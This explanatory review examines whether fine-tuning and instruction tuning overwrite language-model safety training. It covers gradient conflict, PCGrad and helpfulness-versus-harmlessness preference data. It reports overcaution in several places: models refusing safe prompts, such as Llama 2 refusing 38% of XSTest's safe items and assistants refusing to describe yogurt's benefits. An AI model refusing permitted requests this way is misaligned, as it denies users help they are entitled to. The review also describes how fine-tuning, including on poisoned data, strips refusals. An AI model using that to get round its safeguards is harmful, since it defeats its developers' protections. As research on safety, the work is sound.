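# Does instruction tuning overwrite safety training as a conflicting task?

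## Safety training, instruction tuning and the claim that one overwrites the other

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to do what users ask, and also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. When someone trains a finished model further on ordinary data, with no harmful requests or answers in it, the new model often complies with requests that the old one refused. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this in Meta's Llama-2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They offered two possible reasons: the model might forget its earlier safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness might be in tension.

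The idea of a tension has since grown into a more specific claim, stated in terms from multi-task learning, which studies how to train one network on several tasks at once. The claim is that safety and helpfulness are conflicting tasks that share one set of weights, so training on one overwrites the other. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *When Safety Routing Breaks* but describe it as the dominant one. They state it in terms of gradients, which set the direction of each change to the weights: some fine-tuning examples have gradients that conflict with safety, "so utility updates overwrite safety updates".

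### How a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice answering requests.

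In instruction tuning, developers collect requests x with good answers y and adjust the model's weights θ to minimise the average of −log π_θ(y | x) over the examples, where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. This makes the good answers more likely. A company that later adapts the model to its own work uses the same loss, perhaps on a public collection of instructions such as Alpaca or Dolly, or on school mathematics problems. The term "instruction tuning" covers that later fine-tuning too.

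Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to choose between two responses at each turn of a conversation. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, also known as a reward model, that scores responses. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses with higher scores.

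Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, bypasses the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. For each pair the loss is −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), where r(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. r(y) measures how much likelier an answer has become than it was under the reference model, which is normally the model before DPO. The loss falls as r(chosen) increases relative to r(rejected). Reinforcement learning has moved away from human preferences where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same question and, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, scores each by its reward relative to the rest of the group.

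Safety training uses these same methods on different data. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals for supervised training, and make the refusal the chosen answer for preference training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives a typical method for building preference pairs, which is to sample three answers from the model to each harmful prompt and keep the prompt if they include both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Bai and colleagues collected their harmlessness data by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then mark the more harmful of two responses.

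Developers have a practical reason to train helpfulness and refusal together, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse harmless requests too. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models only on refusals. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. Adding helpful examples made the models more selective, and models trained on the best mixtures refused about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14 to 23% of harmless ones.

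### Which training comes later

Developers usually do safety training after instruction tuning or at the same time, whereas "overwriting" suggests that safety training comes first. For example, the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version built for direct answers, contain about 110,000 safety prompts out of 2.15 million, and the DPO data contain about 27,000 out of 260,000. The reinforcement learning that follows uses general chat, mathematics and code.

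Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage with SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them and the instruction-tuned model to 3.0%. DPO raised the rate, reinforcement learning lowered it again, and the final model stood at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate went from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. Most of the safety in this model therefore arrived during instruction tuning, from a data mixture that was about 5% safety prompts. (The fall covers two rounds of supervised training, since Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model from one they had already tuned to reason step by step.)

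The training stages can also come in other orders. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds safety into pretraining. Before any instruction tuning, this cut the share of successful attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% with a variant of the method. Stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then another round of each.

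The worry about overwriting is mostly about training that happens after safety training, either in a later stage of the same pipeline or, more often, when a different developer adapts a released model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe such adaptation as routine and suspect that most well-intentioned developers do not know they are deploying a less safe model. Some providers sell adaptation as a service, where the customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the model.

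Later training can change all the weights (full fine-tuning) or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold about 65,000. Guo and colleagues find that LoRA reduces safety far less than full fine-tuning does on small data sets, so a result for one method does not carry over to the other.

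### How researchers measure refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Researchers send the model a fixed list of these requests, and a judge, now usually another language model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Despite the word "attack", most studies of fine-tuning use plain requests without any trick and test only whether the model still refuses them.

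*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model should refuse a request for a way to kill a person but answer a request for a way to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The test suite has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It exists because a model can get an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing everything, so an ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

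Studies also define success differently. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests based on Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and counted only answers that scored 5 in their "harmfulness rate". Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's judge, which checks whether the answer gives substantial help with the request. Latif and colleagues judged the visible reasoning separately from the final answer, because a model can write harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse.

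Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) are unsound. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, which depends on the kinds of request, the criteria for success and how repeated attempts are counted. The judge that scores the responses also only approximates those criteria. Scores vary by chance as well. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, and in the most extreme case its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

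### Joint and sequential training

The word "conflict" applies to two different situations, and much of the confusion about overwriting comes from moving between them.

Joint training optimises both objectives at every step. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) write this as minimising L_user(θ) + ρ·L_align(θ), where L_user is the loss on the user's task, L_align is the loss on a set of safety examples, and the constant ρ sets the balance between them. Each update therefore sums two gradients, one per task, which partly cancel if they point in opposing directions. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which uses the same kind of sum, calls this "destructive interference". But the safety term also limits the damage, because an update that makes refusals less likely raises the safety loss, whose gradient then counteracts the change in later steps. This is multi-task optimisation in the strict sense,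 and the instruction tuning of Olmo 3 is an example.

In sequential training, a model stops training on the first objective before it starts on the second. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning as the second. The provider wants the safety loss to be about the same after fine-tuning as before, but ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the customer's data, so the safety loss can rise unchecked. The paper classes this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while training on data that no longer exercises it. A researcher can still compute a safety gradient during fine-tuning and compare it with the task gradient, but the safety gradient plays no part in the update.

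Adding a few safety examples to the user's data makes the training joint. Yi and colleagues do this for each defence that needs safety data, giving it 100 safety examples to use alongside 1,000 examples from the user. Many experiments, including some by Yi and colleagues and some by Alssum and colleagues, poison the user's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Those examples directly contradict the refusals the model learned earlier, so a conflict found in such an experiment may be absent when the data are harmless.

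### Four propositions

The claim that instruction tuning overwrites safety training as a conflicting task combines four propositions, and any of them could hold without the rest.

1. The two objectives call for different answers. Bai and colleagues wrote that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition". If the opposition is real, some requests have no answer that satisfies both, and a model trained jointly must give up some of one to gain some of the other, however large it is. If the objectives merely apply to different requests, one model can explain how to kill the process and decline to explain how to kill the person, and joint training should do well on both. For harmless data the proposition needs restating, because they contain no request that a safe model ought to refuse. Any opposition would have to lie in how the model generalises from them, for example by learning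 to comply with whatever it receives.

2. The gradients oppose each other. Gradient conflict is a negative cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients, so that a small step that improves one worsens the other. If it explains the loss, the similarity should be negative while harmless fine-tuning is weakening refusals, and the examples with the strongest conflict should do the most damage. Guo and colleagues draw a sharper prediction, that data free of conflicting examples should leave safety intact. They test it by ranking Alpaca's examples by gradient, fine-tuning on the hundred with the least conflict, and comparing the result with that from a random hundred.

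3. Later training erases what safety training put in. This is overwriting in the literal sense. It predicts that the fine-tuned model has lost the internal signals that led to refusal, and that teaching it to refuse again takes about as much data as the first time. The rival possibility is that fine-tuning only bypasses those signals, which remain in the network but no longer decide the output. In that case a handful of refusals, or merely starting the model's answer with an apology, should bring much of the old behaviour back. The ASR cannot separate the two possibilities, because it is high in both.

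4. Removing the opposition prevents the loss. If conflict is the cause, a method that deletes only the opposing part of each task gradient should keep the refusals and cost the task little. Testing this takes care. Finding the opposing part requires a safety gradient, and so a supply of safety examples throughout training, which turns sequential training into joint training. A low ASR at the end might then come from the examples and owe nothing to the deletion. The comparison that would tell is with a run that trains on the same safety examples and deletes nothing.

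## What it means for two training tasks to conflict

In multi-task learning, developers usually minimise a joint loss, which is a weighted sum of the losses L_i(θ) on the separate tasks:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + …

The coefficients w_i set how much each task counts. Researchers call this scalarisation because it combines several losses into one number, a scalar. Yi and colleagues' joint fine-tuning loss, L_user + ρ·L_align, is an example with two tasks.

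Mixing data has the same effect as choosing coefficients. If a share w_i of the training examples comes from task i, the expected loss is the weighted sum above. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) set their coefficients this way in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* Safety prompts make up about 5% of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, so by this measure safety has a coefficient of roughly 0.05.

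One setting of the weights dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. A setting that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of all such settings. Along the front, one task can improve only if another gets worse. Xin and colleagues explain that any setting that minimises a weighted sum of the losses with positive coefficients is Pareto optimal. If the losses are also convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), every point on the front minimises some weighted sum, so a developer can find the whole front by trying different coefficients. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) point out in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* that a weighted sum can then recover only the convex parts of the front.

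Ordinary fine-tuning on a user's data sets the coefficient on safety to zero, so the result is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal. Many settings of the weights may fit the user's data equally well but differ in how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. A fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals may therefore be dominated by one that does the user's task just as well and still refuses. In that case, the model could have learned the task without losing safety.

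### Gradient conflict

Two tasks can pull in different directions at one training step without competing at the end of training. The gradient g_i of a loss points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights along −g_i. For a user's task with gradient g_u and safety with gradient g_s, the cosine similarity is

cos φ = (g_u · g_s) / (|g_u| |g_s|),

and the gradients conflict when it is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, use this definition and add a measure of how similar the gradients are in length, the gradient magnitude similarity:

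Φ = 2|g_u||g_s| / (|g_u|² + |g_s|²).

Φ is 1 when the two gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as the ratio of the longer to the shorter increases. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, Φ is about 0.2.

For example, in a network with two weights, a user gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 2) have a dot product of −2, a cosine of −0.32 and a Φ of 0.90. The gradients conflict because a step that lowers the loss on the user's task increases the second weight, which raises the safety loss.

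Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". The sum of the task gradients is the gradient of the joint loss, so a small enough step against it lowers the joint loss whatever the angle between them. In the example, the sum is (3, 1). Its dot products with the user's gradient (8) and safety's gradient (2) are both positive, so a small enough step against the sum lowers both losses despite the conflict.

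Gradient conflict is the normal end state of joint training. At a minimum of the joint loss, the two tasks' weighted gradients sum to zero, so unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Complete conflict can therefore occur even when a network has reached the best available compromise between two tasks.

### Projecting conflicting gradients

Yu and colleagues propose that conflict between gradients does harm when it coincides with two other conditions, a combination they call the "tragic triad". One condition is a large difference in the gradients' magnitudes, so that the larger gradient dominates the sum. The other is high positive curvature, which means the joint loss bends steeply upwards along the step. The dominant task then gains less from the step, and the other task loses more, than the gradients alone would indicate.

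Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the conflict and leaves the other two conditions alone. At each training step it works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. For each pair of tasks, check the sign of the cosine. If it is not negative, change nothing.
3. If it is negative, replace g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j. This subtracts the part of g_i that points against g_j and leaves the part at right angles to it.
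4. With more than two tasks, repeat this for the other tasks in random order. Then add up the altered gradients and hand the sum to the usual optimiser.

In the example, the user gradient becomes (3, −1) + ½(0, 2) = (3, 0), and the safety gradient becomes (0, 2) + ⅕(3, −1) = (0.6, 1.8). They add up to (3.6, 1.8), which is 1.2 times the original user gradient plus 1.5 times the original safety gradient, so PCGrad takes the same step as a weighted sum with those coefficients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with coefficients that can change at every step.

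Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about PCGrad with two tasks. Theorem 1 assumes that both losses are convex and that the joint gradient changes by at most a constant M per unit of distance. With a learning rate r of at most 1/M, PCGrad then converges either to the minimum of the joint loss or to a point where the cosine is exactly −1. Such a point may not minimize the joint loss. If the gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), their sum is (2, 0) and ordinary training would continue, but both projections are zero, so PCGrad stops. Yu and colleagues reply that training estimates gradients from small random batches, and the noise makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely. The theorem does not show that PCGrad beats plain gradient descent, which reaches the minimum under the same assumptions.

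Theorem 2 drops convexity and compares a single step of each method from the same point. It assumes that the curvature along the joint gradient g is at least ℓ|g|², for some constant ℓ no larger than M. PCGrad then ends at a joint loss no higher than the plain step does if three conditions hold:

- cos φ ≤ −Φ
- ℓ ≥ ξM, where ξ = (1 − cos²φ)·|g₁ − g₂|² / |g₁ + g₂|²
- r ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξM)

The condition on the cosine depends on both how strongly the gradients conflict and how much their lengths differ. Two gradients of equal length meet it only if they point in exactly opposite directions, but a cosine of −0.2 is enough when one is ten times as long as the other. The gradients in the example do not meet it.

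Because ℓ is no larger than M, the condition on r requires a learning rate of at least 2/M. This is twice the largest rate that Theorem 1 allows, so the two guarantees never cover the same training run. On a quadratic loss, a plain gradient step at that rate does not lower the joint loss. Theorem 2 therefore covers cases where ordinary training overshoots, and shows that PCGrad does at least as well there. The guarantee applies only to the joint loss after one step, not to either task separately or to performance on new data.

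### The harm that projection leaves

In sequential training, where each step follows the user's gradient alone, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the safety loss:

ΔL_safety ≈ −r (g_u · g_s) + ½ r² (g_uᵀ H g_u)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss, and g_uᵀ H g_u measures that loss's curvature along the user's gradient. The first term is the harm that gradient conflict measures. The second depends only on how far the weights move and how sharply the safety loss curves in that direction.

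Suppose that in the example the learning rate is 0.1 and the safety loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and none along the second. The first-order harm is −0.1 × (−2) = 0.2. The second-order harm is ½ × 0.01 × 10 × 3² = 0.45, so the safety loss rises by a total of 0.65. Projection changes the user gradient from (3, −1) to (3, 0), which removes the 0.2. The 0.45 remains because it comes from movement along the first weight, which projection doesn't change.

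Smaller steps help only if the safety gradient is recomputed as the weights change. Suppose the user gradient stays the same and training takes ten steps at a rate of 0.01. Without projection, the weights end up in the same place and the safety loss again rises by 0.65. If PCGrad recomputes the safety gradient before every step, the total harm is at most 0.045, because the projection removes the conflict that appears as the safety gradient grows. If the developer computes the safety gradient only once, at the start, the harm is 0.45 as before.

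Thorough safety training should leave a model at a minimum of the safety loss, where the safety gradient is zero. The cosine between the safety and user gradients is undefined there, and close to the minimum it mostly reflects noise. PCGrad has nothing to project at the minimum, yet a user step of the same size still raises the safety loss by 0.45. After that step, the safety gradient is (−3, 0) and its cosine with the unchanged user gradient is −0.95. This strong conflict appeared because the step moved the weights. A negative cosine measured partway through fine-tuning may likewise result from earlier damage.

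### Conflict as a diagnosis

In PCGrad's first tests, Yu and colleagues reported that it learned all of a set of ten simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World collection and about 70% of a set of fifty, while an ordinary network trained on the same tasks learned fewer than half. In 2022, two groups re-examined such results and concluded that the ordinary networks had been poorly tuned.

Kurin and colleagues repeated the Meta-World experiments after stabilising ordinary training with standard techniques, including rescaled rewards and a larger store of past experience. None of the special optimisers then did significantly better than simply minimising the sum of the losses. A run on fifty tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On CelebA, where a network labels photographs of faces with 40 attributes, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum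 and no more accurate.

Kurin and colleagues argue that PCGrad and similar methods reduce overfitting, partly because they can stop at points where training on the plain sum of the losses would continue. Without measures against overfitting, training on the plain sum quickly drove the CelebA training losses towards their minimum, so conflict had not stopped the network from fitting the tasks together. They call this a partial explanation and do not rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

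Xin and colleagues compared the special optimisers with tuned coefficients. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. PCGrad and the other methods only reached points on the front that these simple mixtures had already traced. In most runs, the methods' implied coefficients barely changed during training, so the methods were in effect fixed weighted sums. They then replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had only about 610,000 examples. An unequal mixture, close to 30–70, gave the best test results on both languages, and the special optimisers did clearly worse. They also found that a coarse search for the learning rate varied the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, which is enough to make a new method look better.

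Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training while the loss was still falling steadily, as one would expect if the gradients approach exact opposition at the joint minimum. On DomainNet, which contains images in six styles, their smaller model averaged 42.8% accuracy with PCGrad, 46.8% with equal coefficients and 48.0% with tuned coefficients. On CelebA, the methods performed almost equally well.

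Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained an image classifier on the same target task alongside different sets of other tasks, which varied the amount of conflict. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation, including sharper minima, but had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. When the target task was recognising kinds of fish, the set with the most conflict gave the best accuracy.

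Defenders of the special methods can reply that Yu and colleagues never claimed that conflict alone was harmful, so a weak correlation between conflict and performance does not refute the tragic triad, though it does undermine using the cosine alone as a diagnosis. They can also point out that Royer and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may miss parts of the front, although they did not see this in practice, and note that the search for good coefficients grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With only a user's task and safety, however, there is one ratio to tune.

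Celik and colleagues draw a random set of coefficients for each batch and feed it to the later layers of the network, which learn to adapt to it. They report better results than both plain training and special multi-task methods. This is evidence that a fixed weighted sum can be improved on, though the method does not measure or remove gradient conflict.

The critics' experiments all use joint training, so they do not show what happens when the safety loss has a coefficient of zero. They matter most for remedies that add safety examples to fine-tuning. Those remedies should have to outperform a plain mixture with a well-tuned share of safety examples.

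### Tests on language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, robots and small translation models. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022), an early study of a pretrained language model, compared two versions of Google's T5. One has separate output layers for each task, and the other shares every weight and produces all its answers as text. Joint training helped or hurt each task by similar amounts in the two designs. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it lowered the performance of both by nearly 2.5% on average.

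Gradients for different tasks can differ greatly in length in language models. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on several tasks at once with reinforcement learning. The squared gradient length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, which corresponds to a Φ of about 0.34. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. The task with the longest gradient can therefore dominate the updates without improving much itself, whether or not the gradient directions conflict.

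PCGrad does not correct a difference in length between two gradients that are nearly perpendicular (cosine near zero), because there is almost nothing to project and the method reduces to adding them. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) describes this case in models that both interpret and generate images.

A cosine over the whole network can also hide conflicts in parts of it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied instruction tuning on several paraphrases of each prompt. The gradients for different paraphrases had consistently positive cosines, but for 57% of the trained weights, at least two paraphrases gave gradients of opposite sign. Merging the gradients in a way that resolves these conflicts nearly halved the variation in performance between phrasings on fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Sadrieh cites the 2022 critics and answers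 them by comparing against several strong baselines. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that conflicts between languages concentrate in a few layers, and resolves them there.

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of conflict as a predictor. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in 63 configurations on two synthetic tasks: producing a coloured grid from a description, and answering questions about a grid. No measure of directional conflict across the whole network, taken a quarter of the way through training, clearly predicted the final balance between the tasks, though conflict in one of the six layers did, with a rank correlation of −0.36. When the researchers suppressed conflict to varying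 degrees and held the data and training schedule fixed, the final scores did not respond. However, the average cosine between the tasks' gradients was only 0.001 by the end of plain training, so the result may not carry over to tasks whose gradients are strongly opposed. The researchers also say that a test this small cannot refute claims about full-size models.

Work on language models with competing objectives gives the critics only partial support. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, used reinforcement learning to make models' mathematical answers accurate, concise and clear, and compared nine ways of combining the three objectives (PCGrad was not one of them). On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while the answers became shorter and clearer. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this happened only with the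 linear weighted sum. Most of the special methods improved all three objectives together, so here they had an advantage over a simple sum.

But the interference also arose where the gradients did not strongly conflict. Lu and Jiang derive a different condition. To first order, raising the combined score improves an objective if that objective's reward covaries positively with the combined score across the model's own answers. If the answers that score well for being short and clear are also more often wrong, raising the combined score lowers accuracy. This condition predicts only the next small change. To explain why interference harms one model and not another, they examine the shape of the training objective, which depends partly on how much probability the model already assigns to the best answer.

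## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness call for different answers

The idea that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict goes back to some of the earliest preference data for assistants. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, which ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one objective did much worse than chance on the other, usually giving the worse answer the higher score. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and the largest models were the least affected when the mixture was uneven. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not make large models worse, so not every added task caused a conflict.

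The tension also appeared in the assistants' behavior. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to having crowdworkers mark the more harmful reply, which showed what to avoid but gave no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. A model could probably score very well by saying "I can't answer that" to anything sensitive. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Such a reply would be both harmless and helpful, which suggests that some of the opposition came from how they had measured harmlessness.

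### Conflicts between labels

Later data sets have labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness on the same two answers, so researchers can count how often the labels disagree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, call such a disagreement a preference conflict. They found conflicts in 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a collection of answers to safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, which contains ratings of general qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the rate was 11.86% for three objectives and 17.94% for five.

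In DPO, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a pair of answers when one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless. Let a be the more helpful answer, b the more harmless one, and z = β(r(a) − r(b)). The helpfulness loss is −log σ(z) and the harmlessness loss is −log σ(−z), so their gradients point in opposite directions. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the combined gradient is (σ(z) − w)∇z, which vanishes when σ(z) = w. If the weights are equal, this happens at z = 0, where the model starts, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

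Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflict by training models on equally large subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict made the models worse at both objectives. At 90%, one method, which trains a model for each objective and averages their weights, performed about the same as the starting model. But less conflict narrowed the range of trade-offs the models could offer.

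However, a conflict between two answers does not show that the request lacks a third answer that does well on both counts. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, give examples that separate the possibilities. They scored answers with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness:

| Request | Answer A | Answer B | Helpfulness, A minus B | Harmlessness, A minus B |
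|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | Declines | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| Help with a phishing website | Declines and offers guidance on building a legitimate site | Declines and warns of legal consequences | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| A senator's home address | Declines | Declines with the same closing sentence | −0.25 | +2.69 |

All three pairs count as conflicts, but only the choice between giving the address and declining is a real trade-off. Neither answer about phishing helps the user steal data, and the one that offers an alternative is far more useful. The two refusals to give the address differ only in their phrasing.

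These are selected examples, so they do not show how common each case is. Conflicts made up 50 to 60% of the pairs that Vu and colleagues' method selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety data set, but the method favours pairs on which the model cannot match both labels. When the researchers excluded conflicting pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and data set. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found conflict harmful. The results may differ because Vu and colleagues chose the labels they expected to change the model most, and could ask for a label on one objective without the other.

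Li and colleagues' remedy also suggests that many conflicts are avoidable. Their models write new answers, review and revise them, and keep those that appear to beat both original answers on both objectives. Training the models to prefer the new answers raised rewards on BeaverTails by an average of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 points for harmlessness. The models use their own reward estimates to choose which answers to keep, so some of the new answers may not be better on both objectives.

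### What the labels measure

Reward models can disagree even more often than labels do. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored a model's answers with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness in *Which Preferences to Train On?* The two reward models ranked only 26% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result was almost identical on prompts from BeaverTails and from HH-RLHF, the data set Bai and colleagues collected.

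Both figures depend on a harmlessness model trained on HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues found that assistants trained mainly to score well on it refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt, and that the model rewarded these refusals. A second harmlessness model, which the researchers had not used to train the assistants, penalised them. Some of the measured conflict is therefore between helpfulness and a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

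A harmlessness label also only ranks two answers, which may both be safe or both be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of answers in two data sets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the answers labelled as safer were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, and an answer could be rejected just for being less helpful. Only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs in the two sets had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. If both answers are unsafe, a disagreement between the helpfulness and harmlessness labels is little evidence of whether a good refusal would have been unhelpful.

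The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF come from separate conversations, so the two objectives do not give opposing labels to the same pair. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) calls this a distributional conflict rather than a label conflict. Fine-tuning on harmless data after safety training is closer to the distributional case, because the refusals and the new task concern different requests.

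Direct conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can be rare outside data built around harmful requests. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between two answers with their safety ratings of the same answers. The clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmless in only 4.0% of 5,162 votes. In 46.0%, they rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness than the other, mostly because the two tied. The votes express overall preference and not helpfulness alone, but they show that two standards can differ without often conflicting.

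### Conflict rates as predictors

If conflict rates measure something real, they should predict which objectives a model can improve together. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested this in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* by pairing helpfulness with seven other qualities. They trained models with a version of DPO that puts an adjustable weight on each objective in the pair.

The prediction held on HelpSteer, which has human ratings. Helpfulness conflicted with correctness in 2.7% of pairs and with coherence in 6.7%, and training improved both objectives at every weight. Helpfulness conflicted with concision in 77.4% of pairs, and training did not improve both at any weight.

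The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Conflict rates were only 16 to 19%, but scores for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following fell at every weight. The trained models wrote very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a control on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which brought the results closer to the prediction. They could not tell whether the answers had improved or the reward model was biased against repetition. So a trade-off measured after training can come from how a model generates text and how researchers score it.

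Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness using PKU-SafeRLHF, but did not calculate a conflict rate for the pair. As the weight on helpfulness increased, the models became more helpful and less harmless. The evidence for this trade-off comes from a single run per weight and from data built around safety, so it does not show that a model must become less safe when it learns to help with other requests.

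### Reward models trained on one objective or both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict in reward models, which score answers. They used HH-RLHF to train six base models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. They repeated each combination of base model and data with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models. They then measured how often each reward model scored the best answer highest on 17 helpfulness tasks (chat and reasoning) and eight harmlessness tasks.

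Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure is behavioural retention: of the test items that at least one of the single-objective models got right, the share that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one test of ordinary instruction-following and 0.87 on refusals of offensive requests, but was only about 0.24 on some tests with attractive answers that fail to follow the instruction. They conclude that the two objectives interfere when a model learns them together.

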